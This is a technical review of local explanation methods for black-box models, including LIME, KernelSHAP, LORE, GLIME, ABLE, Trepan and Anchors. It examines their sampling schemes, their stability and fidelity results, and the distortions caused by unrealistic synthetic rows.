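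With ten columns and four bins, the theorem guarantees a bound on the error only above $10^{16}$ rows. In the experiments, the coefficients agree closely with the formula at 5,000 rows, so the bound is very loose at ordinary widths. But Garreau and von Luxburg warn that convergence is slow for widths below 1 and more than about ten columns. *GLIME* (2023) also attributes LIME's instability on images to small widths, which leave most samples with tiny weights.

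The width also affects the converged values when the model isn't linear. As the width shrinks to zero, so do all the coefficients, and they can change sign along the way. Garreau and von Luxburg show this sign change for a wine feature, and recommend large widths partly because of it.

Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on the German credit data set, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, and ran LIME with two widths. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. They don't report how many signs change between two runs at the same width, so some of these changes could be noise in coefficients near zero.

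An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), suggested that the kernel width could hide a feature even in a linear model. It analyzed a simplified LIME that draws each column from one normal distribution and weights rows by their actual distance from the case. For the model $10x_1-10x_2$, at a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappeared. With LIME's default bins and weights, the width can't hide a feature in a linear model because it cancels out, but the number of bins can.

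### Repeat runs on houses and bicycles

The closed form gives the centre of LIME's answers. Gruber measured the spread around it by running the R package repeatedly on two data sets. The first was Boston Housing, which has 12 numeric features and the median house price as the target. Gruber explained each chosen case 100 times and recorded the interval containing the middle 95% of each coefficient's values. The black box was a random forest and the sampler was the kernel density option, unless a comparison required something else.

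The intervals were wider for an extreme outlier with every feature at its maximum than for a case with every feature at its average. Gruber's more likely explanation is that few synthetic rows fall near the outlier, since the sampler copies the density of the data. The coefficients also varied widely for a decision tree but barely moved for a linear regression.

On the second data set, daily bicycle rentals, Gruber split every numeric feature into four classes at its quartiles, so all the columns were categorical. Explanations were almost equally stable for a case with the most common label in every column and a case with the least common label in every column. The gap between a tree and a linear model was also smaller than on the housing data.

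Quartile bins, the R default, gave much less stable coefficients than kernel density draws. They also did worse than the other samplers in later tests with different sample sizes and models, and Gruber recommends turning binning off. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, because a coefficient compares one bin with the rest when the feature is binned and is a slope when it isn't. With the same number of rows and the same unexplained variation, the standard error for a yes/no column that is "yes" in a quarter of rows, as for a quartile bin, is 2.3 times that for a numeric column with a standard deviation of 1. Gruber compares the spreads of the coefficients without adjusting for their size, so the experiments don't show how much less stable the binned coefficients are relative to their size.

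In the later tests, Gruber picked ten random cases, explained each one ten times and averaged the standard deviations of the coefficients.

- **More synthetic rows** made the explanations steadily more stable on both data sets and with every sampler.
- **More features** had no clear effect. Gruber concludes that users need not worry about a large number of columns as such.
- **A smoother model** helped. Gruber went from a single tree with a minimum node size of 1 to a forest of 91 trees with a minimum of 10, and stability improved.
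- **Overfitting** hurt. With a boosted tree model, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, the coefficients became less stable for as long as extra trees still reduced the training error.

When the explanations vary too much, Gruber advises repeating the run and averaging the coefficients. This has much the same effect as a larger sample, and the repeats also give a confidence interval.

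Gruber's impression was that unrealistic rows did no harm because most of the learners were well regularised (kept from following every detail of the training data). This is plausible for a random forest, whose predictions are averages of training outcomes and so stay within the range of those outcomes. But these experiments measured only how much the coefficients varied, so they couldn't reveal a consistent error like the one in the switching model.

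### A census experiment with a noise floor

Noise also complicates comparisons between explanations. If a coefficient changes after someone alters the data pipeline, the change may be no larger than the difference between two runs on an unchanged pipeline. To study this problem, Patel froze the random forest trained on UCI Adult and explained its predictions for the 120 test cases with LIME and with KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP replaces some of the explained row's values with values from real rows, and divides the gap between the row's prediction and the average prediction among the features.

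Patel then put a rounding step between the explainers and the forest. It replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, for example, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3. LIME ran with its own binning switched off and still sampled unrounded ages.

To measure the noise floor, Patel ran each explainer several times on the unrounded data and recorded how much the weight for age varied between runs. Each value in the table is the median change caused by rounding divided by this variation, so a value above 1 means rounding had a larger effect than the noise.

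| Rounding of age | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 3.23 | 59.43 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 0.59 | 9.06 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.06 | 3.43 |
| 3 bins with equal numbers of people | 1.15 | 17.02 |
| 5 bins with equal numbers of people | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| 10 bins with equal numbers of people | 0.10 | 2.38 |

Rounding changed LIME's weight for age by more than the weight's own noise in two of the six conditions, and KernelSHAP's in all six. When Patel expressed each weight as a share of the total, only one LIME condition remained above the noise. Rounding can still have an effect when the ratio of the change to the noise is below 1. Patel could measure such small effects by using the same random draws with and without rounding, but someone comparing two separate LIME runs couldn't distinguish them from noise.

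LIME was also less consistent than KernelSHAP. In each condition, its weight for age, as a share of the total, varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats. But Patel used only 5,000 synthetic rows per explanation for LIME, compared with about 60,000 rows for KernelSHAP (1,500 combinations of features with 40 real rows for each). Twelve times as many rows would make LIME's noise about 3.5 times smaller, which is roughly the size of the gap.

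Patel offers three possible reasons why LIME responded less to rounding, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. First, LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the prediction, whereas KernelSHAP's values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change has to appear in some feature's value. Second, LIME's noise may hide a real effect. Third, LIME's straight line may average over the steps that rounding creates.

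Because of the default kernel, the last of these probably plays a part. With 12 columns and binning turned off, the weighted ages in LIME's sample have about 93% of the standard deviation of the ages in the training data. The coefficient for age is then close to a single slope across all adult ages, and rounding to the nearest of ten midpoints hardly changes it. LIME's steadiness under fine rounding would then result from how little its explanation depends on the model's behaviour near the person.

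The usual checks showed little of this. The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people, and its area under the ROC curve on the test set, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. The order of the features by importance hardly changed, and the median overlap of the top three was complete in every condition. A user who wanted only a short list of important features would have noticed almost nothing, even though the size of age's contribution changed.

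The changes didn't show up in the surrogate's fit either. LIME returns a weighted $R^2$ with each explanation, and its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six conditions, even where the weight for age had moved by three times the noise. This is because LIME fits a new surrogate to the new predictions each time. A straight line fits both $y=2x$ and $y=3x$ with an $R^2$ of 1, despite their different slopes. $R^2$ also covers all 12 features, so a change in one coefficient can have little effect on it.

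The fit also does not measure noise between runs, because two surrogates can fit their own samples equally well with different coefficients. In a single-feature experiment in *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the kernel made the coefficients more stable but lowered $R^2$, so a user who chooses the width with the best fit may get a less repeatable explanation.

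## Sampling near the decision boundary

An explainer can make its explanation local by drawing all its rows from the region that matters instead of relying on weights, but its designer then has to decide where that region is. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) places it around the part of the decision boundary nearest to the instance being explained. The decision boundary is the surface where the black box's predicted class changes.

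They argue that sampling rows from across the whole data set leads a surrogate to the wrong features. In a decision tree, a feature near the root affects predictions everywhere, while a feature near a leaf affects only a small region. The surrogate tends to pick up features near the root, even when they don't affect the prediction being explained. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants under 60 if their income is above the median, and older applicants if their savings are above the median. One applicant in ten is 60 or over. The model approves a 65-year-old with high savings and a low income. If LIME splits income and savings at their medians and uses a very wide kernel, the coefficients are −0.9 for the low income and 0.1 for the high savings, although the model ignores income for applicants of that age.

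Laugel and colleagues saw this effect on a two-column data set shaped like two interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest and plotted the boundaries of LIME's surrogates for three points. The lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, and one line's slope had the wrong sign.

### Searching for the nearest change of prediction

Their remedy replaces LIME's sampler with a search.

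1. The program draws points in a ball around the case and enlarges the ball until the black box gives some point a different class.
2. It takes the closest such point as a new centre.
3. It draws rows uniformly in a ball around the new centre and passes them to the black box.
4. It fits the surrogate to these rows and their labels.

The ball in step 3 contains rows of both classes, which a small ball around the case itself might not.

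To measure local fidelity, Laugel and colleagues draw test points uniformly from a ball around the case and compare the surrogate's scores with the black box's classes. They use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the surrogate scores a random point of one class above a random point of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the crescents, LIME scored worst in small balls and better in large ones, as one would expect if its surrogates follow the overall shape of the boundary.

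The table gives average scores for random forests trained on the numeric columns of four public data sets. The radius of each test ball was 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest row in the data.

| Data set | LIME | LIME with a tuned kernel width | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
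| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width gained at most 0.03, so most of the improvement comes from where the rows are sampled. The test is also fairly strict, because the test points surround the case rather than the boundary point used to train the surrogate. But the measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a surrogate with the right direction and badly wrong probabilities can get a perfect result. The measure is also undefined when every test point has the same class, as happens when the case lies far from the boundary. Laugel and colleagues leave the study of radii too small to reach the boundary to later work.

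The method is also narrower than LIME. It describes what would change the decision, which may have little to do with why the model gives a very safe applicant a probability of 0.97 rather than 0.90. It works only for classifiers, since a model that predicts house prices has no decision boundary to search for.

### LORE: breeding rows on both sides

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced an explainer called LORE that also handles categorical columns. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and changes them at random. LORE runs the search twice, once for rows that keep the case's prediction and once for rows that change it. Each run scores a candidate row $z$ with its own fitness function:

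$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z)=I_{b(z)=b(x)}+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I_{z=x}$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z)=I_{b(z)\neq b(x)}+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I_{z=x}$$

Here $x$ is the case, $b$ is the black box's predicted class and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Each $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A row at a distance of 0.1 with the same prediction as the case scores 1.9 in the run that keeps the prediction and 0.9 in the run that changes it. An exact copy of the case scores only 1 and 0 in those runs, so the scoring rewards rows that are near the case but not identical to it.

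With the default settings, each run produces 500 rows.

1. The program starts with 500 copies of the case.
2. It selects the rows with the highest fitness.
3. In crossover, which has a probability of 0.5, two rows swap their values in randomly chosen features.
4. In mutation, which has a probability of 0.2, the program replaces some of a row's values with random draws from the columns' own distributions.
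5. It scores the new rows and returns to step 2, for ten generations in all.

All the rows are identical at first, so crossover has no effect and every new value enters through mutation. Mutation draws a new age from the observed ages and a new job from the observed jobs in proportion to their frequency, regardless of the other values in the row. LORE therefore still uses marginal sampling, but it changes a few columns at a time and discards rows that end up far from the case.

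LORE then fits a decision tree to the 1,000 labelled rows. The conditions on the case's path through the tree become the rule that explains the prediction. Counterfactual rules describe changes that would reverse the prediction. To find them, LORE compares the paths to every leaf with the opposite class and keeps those on which the case fails the fewest conditions. In an example from the paper, the tree predicts that a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 will be refused a loan. The rule is "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900". Two paths to approval each need one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, so LORE keeps them and drops two others that need two changes each.

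### How well the tree matches the model

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on three data sets about people (census incomes, the COMPAS records used to predict reoffending, and German credit applicants), using three types of black box for each. LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the case being explained more often than LIME's surrogate did in six of the nine combinations. For the random forest on COMPAS, the rates were 94% for LORE and 83% for LIME. For the neural network on the census data, LIME had the higher rate, at 99.8% compared with 91.8% for LORE.

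LORE's tree reproduces the black box's predictions almost perfectly, with a reported mean fidelity of 0.993, but this is calculated on the same synthetic rows that the tree learned from. A better test is to build a row that satisfies a counterfactual rule and see whether the black box changes its prediction. On average, only 59% of the changes LORE suggested did change the prediction. Four simpler ways of making the neighbourhood did worse, at 35% to 50%, so the genetic search helps.

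*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) revises the method. The new version generates several neighbourhoods, five by default, fits a tree to each and merges the trees, which makes the rules more stable. Its fitness functions use the black box's probabilities, when available, instead of only the predicted class. It also queries the black box on the counterfactual rows and discards those that don't change the prediction. An explanation took more than five minutes on average.

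The public software samples differently again. According to KDD Lab's library documentation, *lore_sa.neighgen.GeneticGenerator*, mutation picks a category from the list of valid values and a number from the column's range, so rare categories are no longer rare among the mutations. The code in KDD Lab's *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.genetic* swaps a category's one-hot columns as a block, which prevents rows with two occupations. But its current fitness function leaves out the deduction for exact copies, so in the run that searches for cases with the same prediction, nothing can score higher than an unchanged copy of the original case.

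### Distances between mixed rows

"Near" has no fixed meaning when a row contains both an age and a job. Laugel and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the categorical columns. For a table with $m$ columns, $h$ of them categorical, the original LORE uses

$$d(x,z)=\frac{h}{m}\,d_{\text{cat}}(x,z)+\frac{m-h}{m}\,d_{\text{num}}(x,z),$$

where $d_{\text{cat}}$ is the share of categorical columns in which the two rows differ. A single changed label therefore always adds $1/m$, whether a nurse becomes a midwife or a welder.

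For the numeric part, Guidotti and colleagues cite a normalized squared Euclidean distance,

$$d_{\text{num}}(x,z)=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-z)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(z)},$$

in which each variance runs across the numeric cells of one row. This makes the units important. Take an applicant with an age of 22, a loan amount of 10,000 and two categorical columns. Changing one label adds 0.25 to the distance, and halving the loan adds 0.05. Raising the age to 70 adds about 0.000003, so the search would treat the 70-year-old as almost the same person.

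Putting the columns on a common scale fixes this, but the distance has a second flaw. If two rows differ by the same amount in every numeric column, the differences have no variance and the distance is zero. Guidotti and colleagues tried two other distances on the German credit data and found little effect on fidelity. This is weak evidence that the choice of distance doesn't matter, because a tree can fit the rows it was trained on well whichever distance was used to select them.

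### Drawing from the local distribution

A sampler can also stay centred on the case and still avoid LIME's many distant rows. *GLIME* does this by moving the weights into the sampling step. If LIME draws rows from a distribution $P$ and gives each a weight $\pi$, GLIME draws from

$$\tilde P(z)=\frac{\pi(z)\,P(z)}{\sum_t \pi(t)\,P(t)}$$

and weights all rows equally. With enough rows, both methods converge to the same coefficients, provided the ridge penalty is rescaled to match. The saving is in how many rows that takes. For a binned table with ten columns, four bins per column and a kernel width of 0.5, this rule would put each value in the case's own bin with a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.25. All 5,000 rows would count, whereas LIME's weighting leaves about as much information as two or three.

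The main experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, the lists of the 20 most important image regions from different runs had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. (The index is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists.) GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. The paper also derives how many samples are enough to guarantee a given accuracy, and the number is exponentially larger for LIME than for GLIME. It doesn't show that this many are necessary, so LIME may need fewer.

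An explanation can also be stable because the samples hardly differ. The paper's formula gives GLIME a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ of keeping each image region. At a width $\sigma$ of 0.25, it would remove a given region about once in 9 million draws, so nearly every sample would be the original image and the surrogate would come out the same every time.

For numeric columns, GLIME can add normal, Laplace or uniform noise directly to the case's values. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses a related method, ball sampling. To draw a row in a table with $n$ numeric columns, the program draws $n$ standard normal values and divides them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a random direction. It then moves from the case in that direction by a random distance. For even coverage of a ball of radius $r$, the distance is $rU^{1/n}$, where $U$ is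 uniform between 0 and 1. Most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so with ten columns only one row in 1,024 lies within half the radius. Shrestha and colleagues instead choose the distances so that the rows follow a Gaussian kernel, cut off at a maximum radius.

They also replace the linear surrogate with a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0,\text{income}-30{,}000)$, which is zero up to a knot at 30,000 and rises steadily after it. Across five data sets, three types of black box and six kernel widths, the root mean squared error was 65% lower than LIME's on average. Comparison with LEMON, an earlier explainer that uses the same ball sampling but a linear surrogate, helps to separate the effect of the sampling from that of the hinges. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and adding hinges reduced LEMON's error by another 32%.

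The hinges make the explanation harder to summarize. Shrestha and colleagues combine the coefficients of each feature's hinges into one score, but simply adding them can hide a feature's effect. For example, a straight line with a slope of 2 equals $2\max(0,x-t)-2\max(0,t-x)$, whose coefficients sum to zero, so a plain sum would give this feature no importance.

The error figures also depend on the test rows, which come from the same kernel as the new method's training rows. For the wine data, with 13 columns, LIME's default width is 2.7. If the columns are in standard deviations, about a quarter of the test values in each column are more than three standard deviations from the case's value, and fewer than 2 rows in 100 stay within that range in every column. At a width of 4, LIME's error for one wine model was 0.85, higher than the error from predicting a probability of 0.5 for every row.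 LIME's line was fitted to rows within the range of the data and then tested far outside that range. The comparison is fairer at small widths, but all the errors can be small there because the model is almost flat.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues, finds points near the boundary with adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to a row that changes its prediction. It draws 150 points within a distance of 0.2 of the case and attacks each one until its class changes, then attacks the changed point until the class changes back. The two points these attacks produce form a pair that closely brackets the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the 150 pairs as the surrogate.

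The experiments used three neural networks for each of six data sets. Three of ABLE's four variants use the network's gradients, which a model that returns only predictions doesn't provide. The fourth, based on an attack called HopSkipJump, needs only predictions, but took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

| Method | Mean $R^2$ | Mean stability |
|---|---|---|
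| ABLE, three variants with gradients | 0.88–0.91 | 0.92–0.93 |
| ABLE, queries only | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| GLIME | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Stability here is the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after a small change to the case. GLIME had a large advantage on images but not on these tables, where its $R^2$ was the same as LIME's.

The gap in $R^2$ between ABLE and LIME is harder to interpret because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lie within 0.2 of the case, where a smooth network's output is close to linear, while LIME's are spread across the data. Part of the gap may therefore be due to ABLE's easier test.

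The sampling is also questionable for categorical columns, because the experiments code each label as a whole number and then standardize the column. With ten equally common labels, neighbouring codes are 0.35 standard deviations apart, so a point within 0.2 of the case cannot have a different label, only a fractional code such as 6.1 when 6 means "nurse". All 22 columns of the mushroom data are categorical, so the $R^2$ of up to 0.99 there describes the network's behaviour at points that no mushroom could occupy.

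### Close but impossible

Boundary methods look for the nearest change of prediction, whether or not real data occur there. In the earlier example, two features always lie within 0.1 of each other, and the case to be explained is at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the model changes its prediction when the features add up to more than 1.5, as they do in some real rows, and also when they differ by more than 0.2, where it had no training data. The first boundary is 0.35 away from the case and the second is 0.14 away, so a ball growing around the case reaches the second one first, at a point such as (0.6, 0.4). If the explainer then samples within 0.05 of that point, every synthetic row is off-distribution, compared with 81% under uniform draws. The surrogate attributes the decision to the difference between the features, although no real row has a difference that large.

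LORE can do the same with categories. Suppose the tree that predicts a hospital stay from pregnancy alone is applied to a table with 12 columns, and LORE explains its prediction for a man. In the run that searches for points with a different prediction, the same man made pregnant has a fitness of 1.92, while a pregnant woman who otherwise matches him has a fitness of 1.83. Selection therefore favours pregnant men, who could fill much of that half of the neighbourhood, compared with 2.5% of rows when each feature is drawn separately.

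*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) calls the result "phantom branches", parts of the tree that cover only generated rows, and warns that they produce false counterfactuals. Querying the black box again, as the 2022 version of LORE does, would not remove the pregnant man, because the model does change its prediction for him. A user can detect such a branch by counting the real rows that satisfy its conditions, using the test set from which LORE takes its column distributions.

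## Trepan and Anchors: sampling under the conditions of a rule

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents Trepan, an early explainer that summarizes a whole neural network, rather than a single prediction, as a decision tree. Each condition along a branch of the tree excludes more of the real rows, so few may satisfy them all, even when the branch describes people who exist. Trepan therefore makes up rows that meet the conditions.

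### Trepan: topping up the branches

Trepan replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions, then grows a tree from the root. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 rows to choose each split. Where fewer real rows reached a node, it generated the rest.

1. It collects the conditions on the path from the root to the node.
2. It draws a value for each column from that column's own distribution, using frequency counts for categorical features and a kernel density estimate for numeric ones.
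3. It makes sure that the values satisfy all the path's conditions.
4. It passes the finished row to the network and records the predicted class.

One of the data sets had 303 heart patients, and at most about 270 of them were available to grow each tree. The trees could have up to 15 splits. If those splits form a full tree and each divides the patients evenly, only about 34 real patients reach each of the eight lowest splits. An ordinary tree algorithm would choose each of those splits from 34 rows, whereas Trepan adds about 966 synthetic rows.

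Trepan also uses synthetic rows to determine when to stop splitting a node. The node becomes a leaf once the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the rows reaching it have the same predicted class. If every row drawn has the same predicted class, 59 rows are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

A synthetic row can meet the path conditions and still be unrealistic. In the earlier data set of 1,000 people, 50 women are pregnant. At a node for pregnant people, Trepan would keep those 50 rows and add 950 synthetic ones. If it sampled sex from its distribution in the whole data set, about 475 of the synthetic rows would be pregnant men.

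The 1996 paper describes only distributions estimated from the whole training set. In later descriptions, Trepan re-estimates them at each node from the real rows that reach it. All 50 real rows at this node describe women, so the synthetic rows would too. But Trepan still samples each column independently within the node. And where real rows are scarce, the new estimates may miss a rare label, so Trepan would never draw it there.

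Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test rows. The table also gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained on the true outcomes.

| Data set | Trepan's fidelity to the network | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
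| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The figures also don't show how much the synthetic rows helped, because Trepan differed from C4.5 in its labels and types of split as well, and the experiments didn't test Trepan with only real rows.

### Anchors: a rule that is sufficient for a prediction

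A leaf of Trepan's tree is a rule that nearly always leads to one class. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for such a rule directly, starting from one prediction. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained row satisfies. Rows that satisfy them get the same prediction with high probability, whatever their other columns contain. For a model that predicts income, one anchor for a prediction of at most $50,000 was "no capital gain or loss, never married".

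Two numbers describe a rule $A$:

$$\text{prec}(A)=E_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf 1_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=E_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class of the explained row $x$. The explainer draws rows $z$ from the distribution $D$, or from $D(z\mid A)$ once it has imposed the rule $A$. $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when $f(z)=f(x)$ and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of rows drawn under the rule that get the same prediction as $x$. Coverage is the share of all rows that satisfy the rule, since $A(z)$ is 1 for those rows and 0 for the rest.

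Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach it. A rule that lists every value in the explained row always qualifies, but it covers almost no other rows. Rules for cases near the decision boundary come close to this extreme. For one man with a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed conditions on nine of the 12 features.

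### How many rows the search draws

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each length it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and at the end it returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. It can't calculate the precisions exactly, so it estimates them from synthetic rows.

LIME draws the same number of rows for every explanation, but Anchors draws more only where it needs them to choose between rules, so it uses few queries on rules that are clearly worse. To pick the single best candidate, for example, it repeatedly samples from two rules: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper confidence limit. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit.

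The program then checks the winner against the threshold. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ rows agree with the case, the lower confidence limit is the smallest $q$ for which

$$n\left[\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta,$$

where $\beta$ grows with the required confidence. For a single test at 95% confidence, $\beta$ is about 3. A rule with an observed precision of 0.99 then needs about 120 rows to clear the threshold of 0.95, while a rule at 0.96 needs about 2,700. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, used Hoeffding bounds, which do not get tighter as precision approaches 1. With a bound of that type, the rule at 0.99 would need about 940 rows.

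These limits cover only random error, so drawing more rows doesn't correct for unrealistic ones in $D(z\mid A)$.

### The rest of the row

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues take $D$ from a validation data set. They write that they fix the rule's conditions and sample "the rest of the row as a whole". This could mean drawing real rows that satisfy the rule or writing the rule's values onto any real row.

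Alibi, a widely used explanation library from the company Seldon, does the second. According to its *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, it works as follows.

1. It draws whole rows at random from the training data, whether or not they satisfy the rule.
2. It finds the training rows that do satisfy the rule and picks some of them at random.
3. It copies the values in the rule's columns from the rows in step 2 over those in step 1.
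4. It queries the model and counts how many predictions match the case's.

This is marginal sampling with two blocks of columns. The columns outside the rule keep their links with each other because they come from one real person. The rule's columns usually do too, but the program may take them from different people if fewer training rows satisfy the rule than it has to draw (100 per batch by default). Only the links between the two blocks are always lost, whereas LIME breaks the links between all columns.

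Losing the links between features can still change the rule, as it does for the two trees that predict a hospital stay. The first tree uses only pregnancy, so the rule "pregnant" has a precision of 1. The second tree predicts no stay for a pregnant man. Half of the rows drawn under the rule "pregnant" are men, so the rule's precision for this tree is 0.5, and the search adds the condition "female", which is redundant for real people.

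Numeric conditions depend on the bins as well. Alibi cuts each numeric column at its quartiles by default, and a condition can only place a value above or below one of those cuts. As with LIME's bins, a rule can't show a model threshold that lies between two cuts.

### One rule, two precisions

Suppose a model predicts "low risk" when a person is over 60 and uses no other feature. In a data set of 1,000 people, 200 are retired.

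| | Over 60 | 60 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not retired | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The explained case is a retired woman of 75, and the rule under test is "retired". The model predicts "low risk" for 190 of the 200 real retired people, so the rule has a precision of 0.95. If the explainer changes random rows to "retired", only 25% of the people in the sample are over 60, and the precision falls to 0.25. The other 75% are 60 or under, compared with only 5% of the real retired people.

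Both figures are correct for the rows used to compute them. The first helps someone who knows that a person is retired and wants to predict the model's answer. The second reflects that the model doesn't use retirement, since changing a 40-year-old's status to "retired" wouldn't affect the answer.

The choice of sampler can decide which rule the user sees. Suppose the required precision is 0.9, the age bins have edges at 50 and 70, 40% of people are over 50 and 12% are over 70. "Over 50" fails with either sampler, because only 25 of every 40 people over 50 are over 60. "Over 70" passes with either sampler and has a coverage of 0.12. If the explainer samples real retired people, "retired" also passes, and the user sees it because its coverage is higher, at 0.20. If the explainer sets random rows to "retired", that rule fails and the user sees "over 70". With a bin edge at 60, both samplers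 would give "over 60", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25.

Writing the rule's values onto random rows can also make precision too high. For example, the model doesn't predict "low risk" for a retired man of 55. Among people who meet the rule "retired", it makes the same prediction as his for 5% of the real people but 75% of the synthetic ones.

### Precision on other rows

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for validation rows from three data sets, then counted how often the model gave the predicted answer on the test rows that satisfied each rule. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7% across three types of model, so the rules usually held for the real people in these data sets. Some individual rules could still have done much worse than the average.

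Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, used the same three data sets but counted different rows. They trained small neural networks with binary weights, which they could translate into logical formulas. A counting program then estimated the share of all possible combinations of feature values satisfying an anchor that got the predicted class. Anchors itself had reported an average precision of about 0.99.

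| Data set | Average precision on real test rows (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Mean gap, all combinations (Narodytska and colleagues) | Mean gap, combinations near the case (Narodytska and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 95.6–96.2% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 93.4–95.8% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 96.7–99.7% | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The gaps are the differences between the reported and counted precision. A combination is "near the case" if it differs from the explained row in at most half of the features outside the rule.

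Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are too optimistic. But counting all combinations equally amounts to uniform sampling, so a never-married husband counts as much as a married one. Part of the gap must come from this change of distribution. The results show that these rules are not strictly sufficient, because many possible combinations satisfy the conditions and get another answer, but they don't measure how often this happens with real people.

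### Bins, conflicts and rival rules

*Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) compared five ways of cutting numeric columns into bins. One of them, MDLP, places the cuts where the black box's predictions change and uses as few bins as possible. Each rule was given an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and its coverage, after the coverage was divided by the share of rows with the same prediction as the case being explained. On Titanic passenger data, MDLP scored 0.93 and quartile bins scored 0.42. MDLP also had the best average rank, but on the adult income data quartiles scored 0.98 with all four models, while MDLP scored 0.96 with two and about 0.66 with the other two.

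They compared perturbation methods only on text, where the better choice depended on the data. For a random forest on film reviews, replacing words with other words of the same type scored 0.47 and masking them scored 1. On tweets, replacement scored 0.57 and masking scored 0.27. These scores come from only ten texts per data set.

Two anchors can also contradict each other when one person satisfies both and the rules predict different classes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely because each rule has high precision. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) reran the experiments on the same three data sets with four models and found conflicting anchors in every case.

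High precision limits how many rows two conflicting rules can share, provided both precisions are measured on the same distribution. Every row that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them. If each rule covers 10% of rows and has a precision of 0.95, its exceptions make up at most 0.5% of all rows, so the overlap is at most 1%. When the explainer writes each rule's values onto random rows, each precision is measured on a different distribution and this limit no longer holds. The overlaps that Siala and colleagues found may also contain few real people, since they count two rules as overlapping if any permitted row could satisfy both.

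*ReasonX* (2026) compares Anchors with rules taken from a surrogate decision tree on 100 test cases. The tree's rules had higher precision and coverage on average, and the tree method was 10 to 100 times faster, but Anchors' rules were shorter. Anchors also returned a rule for every case, while the tree method can return none when the tree's confidence is too low, so the tree method's averages may leave out some of the hardest cases.

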